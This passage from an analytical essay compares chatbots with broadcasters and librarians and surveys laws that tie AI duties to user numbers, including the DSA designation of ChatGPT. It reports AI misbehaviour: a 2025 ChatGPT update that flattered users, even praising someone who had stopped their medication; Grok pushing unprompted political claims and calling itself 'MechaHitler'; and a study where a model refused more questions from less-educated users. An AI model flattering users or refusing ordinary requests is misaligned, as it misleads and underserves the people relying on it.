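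Justice Antonin Scalia dissented because he thought the case depended on who chose the content. A video-on-demand company selects the films it offers, while a copy shop only supplies the machine, and he compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. A chatbot fits neither description, since the user makes the request and the company's model composes the result. The majority acknowledged that the user's choice of content might matter more for other kinds of service.

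*Aereo* makes it hard to argue that a mass service is private just because it delivers to one person at a time. But the ruling covers companies that send the same images and sounds to many people, and two people who ask a chatbot about leftover antibiotics will get differently worded answers.

### Counting people who come one after another

EU copyright law had reached the same result as *Aereo* a year earlier. Authors in the EU control any "communication to the public" of their work. TVCatchup streamed British television channels over the internet, with a separate stream for each user. In *ITV v TVCatchup* (2013), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that this one-to-one connection was irrelevant. A "public" is an indeterminate and fairly large number of potential recipients, including those who have access to the same work in succession as well as those who have it at the same time.

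The CJEU applied this test in 2019 to Tom Kabinet, a Dutch website that sold second-hand e-books to members of its reading club. Each sale was to a single member, so the Dutch court that referred the case doubted that there was a public. The CJEU answered that anyone could join the club and that nothing on the site limited a book to one reader at a time, so a substantial number of people could get the same book, one after another. Very small groups do not count as a public, but the CJEU set no minimum number.

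Copyright law counts people who could have obtained the work, whether or not they did, while the Digital Services Act (DSA) counts only people who used a service during a month. A chatbot that opened to everyone in the EU today would have a public under copyright law but almost no users under the DSA.

### Chatbot answers at the EU's highest court

*Like Company v Google* is the first case about generative AI to reach the CJEU. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, published an article about a singer's hope of bringing dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, Bard, as Google then called Gemini, gave the disputed answers when users asked it to summarise a particular web page. Like Company says the answers infringed press publishers' right under EU law over online uses of their work. The CJEU's *Summary of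 the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the chatbot's text as partly identical to the publisher's.

Google's lawyers at Hengeler Mueller reported a hearing before the court's Grand Chamber on 10 March 2026. On 3 November, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General, advised the judges on how to decide. His opinion does not bind them, and their judgment is still to come. The CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release, summarises his advice:

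- The judges should not answer the questions about training, because there is no evidence that Google trained its models on these articles. He added that EU law generally allows such training anyway.
- Publishers own the wording of an article but not its facts. Whether an answer unlawfully copies an article depends partly on whether the chatbot got the text unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall. It also depends on whether the answer reuses the wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.
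- The chatbot generally makes an article available to the public if the article's wording is *systematically* recognisable in its answers to users who ask about it.
- The provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it.

The third point matters most for broadcasting. One close copy could be the result of an unusual prompt, so a court applying Szpunar's test would have to find out how the chatbot usually answers people who ask about the article, even if no two get exactly the same words. This may be the closest European law has come to treating a chatbot's separate answers as one public communication.

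It would be of only limited use to a regulator, though, because the test concerns somebody else's article and does not cover the model's own slant. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar cautioned that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's consequences. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues also urged the judges to be careful in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026), calling the Hungarian court's reference "problematic".

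### One-to-one calls in bulk

American telephone law regulates mass one-to-one communication whether or not the messages are the same. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters there received a call that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. On 8 February the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are covered by the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which generally requires callers to have a person's consent before calling them with "an artificial or prerecorded voice".

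The New Hampshire calls all played one recording, but the ruling also covers an AI voice that has a different conversation with each person. One unlawful call is enough to break the Act. Each person called can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate, so a caller's liability grows steadily with the number of calls. By contrast, a platform's duties under the DSA jump at 45 million users.

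The ruling carries less weight than it did in 2024. In June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court held that trial judges do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act, though the phrase "artificial voice" is easy to apply to a cloned voice. The ruling also fits chatbots poorly because it protects people from calls they did not ask for. In December 2024 OpenAI opened a telephone number that Americans could call to talk to ChatGPT. People who used it started the conversation themselves, like the callers in *Sable*.

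### How similar are the answers?

Copyright law treats separate deliveries as public when their content is the same, and researchers have tried to measure how similar chatbots' answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a product description, from real conversations. They put 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and got 50 answers to each request from each model. They then used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers and score the similarity of any two answers. Close paraphrases score near 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

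When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models in Alibaba's Qwen series produced the same motto word for word.

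*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the similarity. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so comparing them with answers to unrelated requests makes them look very similar. A fairer comparison is with answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Those pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

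Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus, so answers from humans might look much the same. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most of the submissions came from chatbots.

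If rival models share habits, dividing users among several AI companies adds less variety than dividing viewers among several television stations, and a rule that counts each company's users separately would miss the overlap. But metaphors are a poor guide to medical or political answers. When a question has a correct answer, such as whether antibiotics help with a cold (they don't), people generally want everyone to get it.

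### The same model with different users

Chatbot answers also depend on who is asking, though much of the evidence for this comes from models since replaced. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a 2024 OpenAI study by Eloundou and colleagues, changed only the user's name and found no difference in the overall quality of ChatGPT's replies between names associated with different genders or races. Where the name did change the reply, less than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype.

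Other details about the user made more difference. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short descriptions of imaginary users before factual questions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions when the user was described as less educated, with limited English, but 3.6% when there was no description. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe thousands of political figures in English and Chinese, and found that the same model could judge a person differently depending on the language.

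Memory probably makes a chatbot's answers differ more from one user to another. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people. When they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a profile based on a person's earlier chats, it became 45% more likely by their measure to agree with the user too readily. Unlike a television station, a chatbot that remembers its users may therefore tell two neighbours different things about the same dispute.

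Users can also change the answers by rewording their requests, though this helps only those who think to do it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewordings such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the rewording mostly made the most common idea less dominant.

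### One change, every conversation

These differences between users do not show that the conversations are independent, because a company can change every conversation at once by retraining the model or editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them excessively. It praised terrible business ideas and congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

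OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The model had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

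The update sent people different messages, because a flattering chatbot agrees with whatever each person already thinks. Suppose a million supporters of each of two parties ask whether their own party's tax plan is sensible, and the chatbot tells them all that it is. A regulator who added up the answers would find perfect balance, which is roughly what the fairness doctrine required of a station's overall coverage, but nobody would have heard the other side. To detect this fault, a regulator would have to test how the chatbot's answer changes when the user's opinion does, rather than count viewpoints across its whole output.

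The changes to xAI's Grok were closer to an ordinary broadcast. On 14 May 2025, people who mentioned Grok on X got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about baseball or a streaming service. xAI said someone had edited the system prompt without authorisation early that morning to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company then published its system prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

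In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that added instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. As a result, Grok gave extremist replies to extremist posts. xAI removed the instructions and apologised.

In both Grok incidents, a few lines of text changed what Grok told a very large number of people. But Grok was replying in public on X, where anyone could see and compare its replies within hours. ChatGPT's flattery came to light because it was ridiculous and many users posted screenshots of their private conversations. A slight bias toward one political party or one brand of painkiller would be much harder to notice in a single chat.

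### A librarian at every desk

The best reply to the broadcasting comparison is that users start and steer each conversation, so a chatbot is more like a reference librarian than a television station. A librarian answers the question a visitor brings, and the visitor can ask for another source or leave. Nobody regulates a reference desk as a broadcaster, however many people use it, and nearly every American state has a law protecting the privacy of library records.

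Much of the evidence supports this. Different users get different answers, and rewording a request changes the result. Even the answers in the *Like Company* case were replies to people who had named the page they wanted summarised. The comparison also shows why broadcasting rules would be wrong for individual replies. If a student asked a librarian for the best arguments against rent control, the student would be annoyed if the librarian insisted on supplying the other side as well.

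But the user steers only part of the exchange. The student chooses the subject and perhaps the tone, while the company decides how the model treats doubtful evidence and which requests it refuses. People who asked Grok about baseball had not steered it toward South Africa. Chatbots also differ from librarians, who mostly point to what other people have written. American professional guidelines tell librarians to help visitors find medical and legal information without interpreting it, whereas a chatbot usually interprets it.

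The bigger difference is that the United States has more than 100,000 librarians, who trained at different schools and make different mistakes. If one gives bad advice about antibiotics, it affects the people who come to that desk, and a colleague may well correct it. ChatGPT is more like a single librarian at every desk in the country, whose judgement can change everywhere overnight. The comparison is therefore a weaker argument against any duties based on reach, but it is still a good reason not to apply those duties to individual conversations.

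Libraries also have a central layer, since thousands of them take their subject headings from the Library of Congress. When it announced in 2016 that it would stop using the heading "Illegal aliens", members of the House of Representatives tried to prevent the change through a spending bill. The Library replaced the heading in 2021. The politicians didn't need to know what anyone had asked a librarian, because they were arguing about a single decision that would change library catalogues across the country.

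## Which AI rules already depend on the number of users?

A few laws already impose duties on chatbots based on their number of users. The biggest step came on 31 August 2026, when ChatGPT became the first chatbot that the European Commission put in the top tier of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU. California, South Korea and China have also set user thresholds for AI, but these are lower and mostly trigger narrower duties. American laws on AI companions, which deal most directly with private conversation, have no user threshold.

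### ChatGPT joins Google and Bing

The Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, a group that previously included only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission's list showed 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT, 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing. OpenAI supplied the ChatGPT figure, which counts only people who used the feature that searches the web before the model answers.

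That audience grew fast. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reports 11.2 million users in October 2024 and an average of 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just short of the threshold. The average for the next six months was 120.4 million. By September 2026 it had reached 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

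ChatGPT search therefore had nearly three times the required number of users by autumn 2025, but the Commission took about ten more months to act because the DSA has no category for chatbots and officials had to decide whether ChatGPT fitted an existing one. TechRepublic's *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act* reports that, during this period, a Commission spokesman said officials would classify language models "case-by-case".

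Although the law firm Slaughter and May concludes in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) that reach and risk now matter more than the type of platform, a service still needs both enough users and a legal category that fits it to enter the DSA's top tier. A chatbot as popular as ChatGPT that never searched the web might still fall outside that tier.

The European Commission's official announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, allows four months from notification to meet the new duties, "i.e. by January 2027", so OpenAI was still preparing for them in early December 2026. News reports disagreed about the start date. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, and PPC Land gave the end of December. The Commission will share supervision of OpenAI with the Irish regulator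 because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin.

OpenAI will have to assess risks, undergo audits and give researchers access, as other very large services do, but some of these duties are hard to apply to a chatbot. Slaughter and May notes that AI systems change quickly through model updates and there is little guidance on how to assess them. OpenAI will have to assess new features likely to have a critical impact before releasing them, but it is unclear whether this would cover an update like the one in April 2025, which made ChatGPT more flattering without adding a visible feature.

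Researchers' access to data will also differ from their access on social networks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that researchers, including those at nonprofits, will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. A social network has millions of public posts, but ChatGPT's conversations are private, so there is much less to collect. Most serious research will probably depend on a separate procedure that lets vetted researchers request internal data.

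### Why a search engine?

According to the Commission's announcement, ChatGPT is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" because it responds to prompts, "including by searching the web".

Lawyers had already made this argument in more detail. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and that returns results in any format. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) compare ChatGPT with each part of this definition. They argue that a prompt is a query, and that ChatGPT can meet the "all websites" condition even though website owners can opt out of its results, because they can also opt out of Google's, and Google indexes only a fraction of the web. They also argue that "any format" covers a written paragraph as well as a list of links.

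A recital in the EU's AI Act supports them, since it provides that a chatbot may serve as a search engine "to the extent that" it searches, in principle, all websites. That qualifier makes it easier to bring ChatGPT's search feature under the DSA but harder to bring in its other functions.

The argument is weakest on the term "intermediary service", because intermediaries handle other people's information and ChatGPT writes its own answers. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) replies that ChatGPT is a host because it stores users' feedback to improve its results, and Lorente and Gardhouse say much the same about stored prompts. They also cite Philipp Hacker and colleagues' objection that users of a language model request information rather than provide it. Storing prompts may well make OpenAI a host of those prompts, but it does not explain why the model's answers, which carry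 most of the risk, should count as an intermediary's work, and the Commission's two sentences do not address this.

Lorente and Gardhouse, who work at the think tank The Future Society, would have gone further and treated ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. OpenAI would then have to assess the risks of both functions. Their main evidence is custom GPTs, tailored versions of ChatGPT that paying users create with their own instructions and documents. Creators can publish these in a directory that any registered user can search, much as people publish videos on YouTube.

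Custom GPTs look like platform content, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use them. If the Commission counted only users of ChatGPT's public part, as it did for WhatsApp, the total might fall well short of 45 million. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that once ChatGPT is a platform, everyone who submits a prompt should count, because a prompt is a request to store information. By that reasoning, people who use WhatsApp only for private messages would also have counted.

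Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, objects to the platform label for a different reason. Platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload, so calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that the model's output is somebody else's content. That would have been odd, but the danger is probably smaller than Stan suggests, because the DSA's protection for hosts covers only information that a user provided. It might protect OpenAI if a user's custom GPT contained a libel, but it would not obviously apply to a libel that the model composed.

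### Does the designation cover ordinary conversation?

Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the 159.1 million search users are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience. ChatGPT often answers without searching, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 figure that it used search for 46% of queries.

Stan gives an example based on a Politico report. The DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT for the names of the candidates in a local election. It may not apply when the same person then talks through which of them to vote for, even though that conversation is more likely to influence a vote.

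Lorente and Gardhouse would treat a model as a search engine whether or not it searches the web. They argue that a model trained on much of the web stores that knowledge in its parameters and retrieves it much like looking something up in an index, so it does a search engine's job even offline. This is a fair description of why people use ChatGPT, but it is a stretch as a reading of the law, because a model that answers from memory is not searching any websites. The same reasoning would also make an encyclopedia on a disc a search engine.

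Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a more promising route. The DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", which could include ChatGPT's chat function, and the Commission's decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. In its announcement, the Commission also claims the power to investigate "any related system" where applicable. But Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, so there is precedent for covering only part of an app.

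The comparison with Snapchat is imperfect because users write Snapchat's messages, while OpenAI's models write ChatGPT's answers, with or without a web search. ChatGPT can also search without the user asking. Two people could ask about antibiotics for a cough and get similar advice, but only one of the answers might clearly fall under the DSA. If a model's answers favour one political party, the slant will probably appear both with and without search, and OpenAI could hardly test for it properly in one kind of answer while ignoring the other.

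A narrow reading would also reward OpenAI for making ChatGPT search less often. That would be bad for users, who can check an answer more easily when it comes with links.

### Reach in the EU AI Act

The DSA regulates services, while the EU AI Act also regulates the models behind them. Companies whose models carry "systemic risk" must evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model usually enters this category because of its training compute, but the Act mentions reach in several places as well:

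- Recital 110 states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and its reach.
- Recital 111 says a model should count if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact on the EU market because of its reach.
- Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which has a significant impact on the market because of their reach or because of harm to such things as health, security or fundamental rights.
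- Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model that has not qualified automatically.

The EU AI Act is not quite consistent on whether a large number of users is enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Under recital 111, a mediocre model with an enormous audience could qualify. Article 3(65) seems to require high-impact capabilities first, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and an article prevails over a recital. But Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to that standard, and the word "or" supports the wider reading. The Commission could defend a designation based on reach alone, though the provider would have a serious argument against it.

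Two of the seven criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) concern users. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the market if the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It must also consider the number of registered end-users, but the Act gives no figure for them.

The threshold for businesses is a strange measure of reach. It counts the businesses a model is available to, so a model on a popular cloud service might pass even if few of them ever used it. A free app with 50 million users and no business customers would not trigger the presumption. Neither count includes people who use a chatbot without an account, or who download a model and run it themselves. A model that passes 10,000 also meets only one criterion, and the Commission must still decide whether it belongs in the category.

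The European Commission does not appear to have designated any model because of its reach. It has had little reason to, since the models behind the biggest chatbots generally already qualify through their training compute. The Commission's guidance on AI agents suggests that a model's autonomy or use of tools, both aspects of capability, "can be decisive" for designation.

### A proposal for counting a model's users

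In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published an outside study of how regulators could use the reach criteria, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a given model. People count if they type a prompt or upload a document, but not if they read an AI-written article or have an email caught by an AI spam filter. Röttger and colleagues reason that counting indirect exposure would make the number useless, because nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

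One argument for regulating reach is based on bias. A chatbot influences what information its users see and how it presents that information. The effect on one person may be slight, but across millions of people it could move public opinion. Examples include a model that argues against AI regulation whenever anyone asks about it, one that repeats gender stereotypes in stories, and one that treats American customs as normal everywhere.

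Röttger and colleagues say these risks become a problem for society only when many people use the model, which does not need to be especially capable. They concede that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they conclude that the harms are "almost certainly materialising right now", mostly through ordinary use, because popular models already have many millions of users. Dangerous capabilities could cause far worse harm, but there is no agreement on how likely that is.

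The claim that bias matters only at scale is sensible for elections or public attitudes but less convincing for individuals, since a model that gives worse medical advice to women harms the first woman who follows it. The study also proposes a mechanism and gives examples, but it doesn't measure how much any model has shifted public opinion.

The practical proposal is more detailed. Every company that lets people use a general-purpose model, whether it developed the model or not, would follow these steps each month:

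1. Count the registered users who sent a given model more than a set number of requests. The minimum should be above one, to leave out people who tried it once.
2. Count separate internet addresses for people without accounts, although one person may use several.
3. Count the accounts that sent requests through an application programming interface (API), the connection that lets other companies' software use the model.
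4. Send the totals for each model to the regulator, which adds up the reports from all companies.

Röttger and colleagues expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would exempt small companies and leave hundreds of companies reporting. Reach would matter to a model's systemic risk only at a much higher number of users, probably in the millions. They do not suggest an exact number because nobody has the data to choose one, and they recommend collecting reports for several months first.

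The API count addresses the problem that a model's developer may not know who uses it through other firms' products. Suppose that 6 million people use a model through its developer's own app, 2 million through a bank's assistant and 1 million through an airline's. The developer sees the bank and the airline as two API accounts, so it counts 6,000,002 users. Under the proposal, the bank and the airline would report their own users, bringing the regulator's total to 9,000,002.

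This is a good solution to the undercount, but it can produce an overcount. A customer of the bank who also flies with the airline and uses the developer's app would count three times. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall. That may have been reasonable for separate chatbots, but it is harder to accept for a model such as Gemini, which people may use in their email, on their phone and at work on the same day. To remove the duplicates, companies would have to compare lists of their users, which would mean a large loss of privacy for a better statistic.

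Counting users by model creates another difficulty. Röttger and colleagues want a separate count for each dated version of a model, because the AI Act regulates models and not apps. But companies replace their models every few months, and the count would start from zero with each new version. By the time the regulator had confirmed that a version had millions of users, its successor might be ready. An app's audience is a steadier but less complete measure.

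Röttger and colleagues reject easier methods of counting users. Download counts and internet searches measure popularity rather than use, and they don't show how many of the people counted are in the EU. Surveys would fail because most people don't know which version of a model they are talking to. That leaves the companies' own figures, which the DSA also relies on.

Röttger and colleagues also concede several objections to basing rules on reach. Doing so would cover more companies with weaker models and could distract regulators from the most dangerous ones. Rules about bias are politically contentious. A regulator would need experts on both social effects and security, and it may not have enough of either. Some of the duties also fit better than others. Protecting a model's weights from theft does nothing about bias, though a report on the model's risks could cover it. They leave open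 whether the AI Act even allows the Commission to demand monthly user counts.

### China's two kinds of trigger

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply extra duties based on a service's influence instead of its number of users. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society. These terms come from earlier internet rules, including a 2018 regulation that applies them to forums, chat rooms, live streaming and other services that let the public express opinions or that could move people to act together. The 2018 regulation also requires a new assessment if a large increase in users significantly changes a service's influence, but it does not define "large".

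Chinese regulators have applied the rule broadly to chatbots open to the public, even though a chatbot that answers one person at a time does not obviously give the public a place to express opinions. Hundreds of services have registered. The measures do not cover services that a company uses only internally.

The Chinese measures come closer than any other AI law to the reasoning about influence behind European broadcasting rules, but much depends on what the regulator then requires. The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that undermines state power. In a European risk assessment, a company must look for harm to elections and free expression, while a Chinese assessment partly tests whether the chatbot follows the government's line.

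In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would require a provider to submit a security assessment when it launches such a service, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment would have to cover the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service.

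In a country of 1.4 billion people, 100,000 is about one person in 14,000, whereas the DSA's threshold is one in ten. Unlike the DSA's, the Chinese threshold only triggers a repeat review by the authorities, because every provider is already assessed at the start. Other duties in the draft apply regardless of the number of users, including reminding users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and having a human take over if a user threatens suicide.

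### A million users in California and South Korea

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI system has more than 1 million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in 2024, and a 2025 amendment delayed its start date from January to 2 August 2026. Companies above the threshold must offer a free tool that shows whether their system made an image, video or sound recording. They must also put a hidden marker in such content and let users add a visible label.

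The Act does not cover text, so ChatGPT's advice on antibiotics or political candidates needs no marker, though its images do. The Act also does not specify that the million users must live in California, so a system with few users there could qualify because of its users elsewhere.

A user threshold is a questionable choice for a law against deceptive images. Someone who wants to pass off a fake photograph as real can pick a small image generator that does not have to mark its output, and the fake may still reach millions of people on social media. The threshold does spare small developers the cost of building a detection tool. From January 2027, the amendment also requires social networks and some other platforms with more than 2 million monthly users to show people the origin information that comes with an image. This platform threshold is more closely related to the size of the image's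 audience.

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, a foreign AI company without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of several criteria in a government decree. One is an average of 1 million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year, and others concern revenue. The representative deals with the government on the company's behalf, for instance by submitting safety documents.

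One million daily users is a much higher threshold than California's one million monthly users, but the consequences of crossing it are small. Companies of any size must tell people that a product uses generative AI, and the Act's safety duties for the most advanced systems depend on training compute.

### Companion laws with no threshold

California took a different approach with its companion chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026 after several families had blamed chatbots for the suicides of their teenage children. The law covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which could include general chatbots as well as dedicated companion apps. Customer service bots are exempt.

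An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. It must have a published procedure for conversations about suicide, including referrals to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. These duties do not depend on how many users the app has.

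New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, has no user threshold either. It requires operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and to tell users, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that the companion is not human.

Having no user threshold makes sense for this kind of harm. If a chatbot encourages one teenager to commit suicide, the harm is terrible even if the chatbot has no other users. The duties are also fairly cheap to meet, so there is less reason to exempt small companies from them than from an annual audit. Under the Californian law, however, anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a fault that affects a million users could cost an operator far more than one that affects a hundred.

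| Rule and status | Trigger | Number | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act; in force, extra duties for ChatGPT due by January 2027 | Monthly EU users of a platform or search engine | 45 million | Assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo audits, give researchers data |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII; in force, apparently unused for reach | Registered business users in the EU | 10,000 | None directly; the Commission presumes a high market impact when it considers designating the model |
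| EU AI Act, Annex XIII; in force, apparently unused for reach | Registered end-users | None set | None directly; the Commission considers the number |
| Proposal by Röttger and colleagues; not law | People who directly use a model each month | Probably millions | Reach would count towards designation |
| China's generative AI measures; in force since August 2023 | Ability to shape public opinion or mobilise society | None | Security assessment and algorithm filing |
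| China's rules on human-like AI; draft of December 2025 | Registered or monthly users | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly | A further security assessment |
| California AI Transparency Act; start date 2 August 2026 | Monthly visitors or users | More than 1 million | Detection tool and markers for images, video and sound |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act; in force since January 2026 | Average daily users in South Korea, for foreign companies without an office there | 1 million | Appoint a local representative |
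| California's companion chatbot law; in force since January 2026 | Operating a companion chatbot | None | Disclosure, suicide procedure, protections for minors |
| New York's AI companion law; in force since November 2025 | Operating an AI companion | None | Regular disclosure, suicide procedure |

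## Does the harm an AI system does grow with the number of its users?

Laws with a user threshold assume that an AI system can do more harm when more people use it, but California and New York regulate AI companions regardless of how many users they have. Total harm usually grows with the number of users, though the risk to each user may not. For some of the worst harms, the number of users matters less than what the model can do and who can access it.

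### Separate faults, a shared fault and a single disaster

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a chatbot makes mistakes at random and each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmed in a year, regardless of whether other users are harmed. With 100 million users, the expected number harmed is 100,000,000 × 0.0001 = 10,000. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the actual number tends to fall from the expected one, is √(100,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999), or about 100. In 19 years out of 20, the total would be between about 9,800 and 10,200. The expected harm grows in proportion to the number of users, and the total is predictable enough for an insurer to price.

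Now suppose that every user depends on the same setting, and that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the setting is wrong and harms them all. The expected number of people harmed per year is still 10,000, but in 9,999 years out of 10,000 nobody is harmed, and in the other one 100 million people are. The standard deviation is 100,000,000 × √(0.0001 × 0.9999), or about 1 million. A regulator could learn almost nothing about this risk from ten years without an incident.

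Real faults mostly fall between these extremes, and when a system has many users, even a slight correlation between their outcomes matters. If *n* is the number of users and ρ is the correlation between any two users' outcomes, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the number of people harmed is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be for separate faults. A correlation of one in a million is too small to notice by comparing pairs of users. Among 1,000 users, it adds about 0.1% to the variance. Among 100 million, it raises the standard deviation from 100 people to about 1,000, and a correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 100,000.

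Splitting the 100 million users equally among ten companies with separate systems would leave the expected harm from shared faults at 10,000 but cut the standard deviation to about 316,000. A fault in at least one system would be about ten times as likely, but it would affect only 10 million people. The split helps only if the companies' faults are separate, and rival models have at least some behaviors in common.

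A single user can cause some disasters, and the victims may never have used the system. Suppose each user has a 1 in 100 million chance, *p*, of using a model to cause a catastrophe, such as an epidemic. If users act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe among *n* users is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That is about 0.001% for 1,000 users and 63% for 100 million. With 100 million users, the average number of catastrophes is one, which still leaves a 37% chance of none.

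| Users | Separate faults: expected number harmed | Shared fault: number harmed if it happens | Single disaster: chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 100 | 1 million | 1% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 100 million | 63% |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 1 billion | 99.995% |

*p* depends on the model's capability, which weakens the case for regulating by reach that the last column seems to make. If a model can't help anyone make a pathogen, *p* is zero however many users it has. If it is ten times as useful to an attacker, the chance reaches 63% with only 10 million users.

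*p* also depends on who the users are. A laboratory's 1,000 screened employees may each pose much less risk than an average member of the public, though a model can also do harm before its release. A thousand people who went looking for a model without safeguards may each pose far more. If each of them had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the group would be as dangerous as the 100 million ordinary users. The danger depends on whether the one dangerous person can get access, and a user count is a poor guide to that.

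All these calculations also hold the risk per user constant as the audience grows, which is probably wrong. The risk may fall, because a company with more users hears about faults sooner and has more money to fix them. It may also rise, because enthusiasts tend to try a product first, and children and seriously ill people come later. The 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared fault is clearly too low for minor faults, since ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's two episodes all happened within a few months in 2025.

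### How far can a conversation move an opinion?

People who want AI rules to depend on how many people a system reaches often cite political influence. The Joint Research Centre's study cited it too, but didn't measure it. In December 2025, two teams published large experiments, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*, on how much a chatbot can change people's minds.

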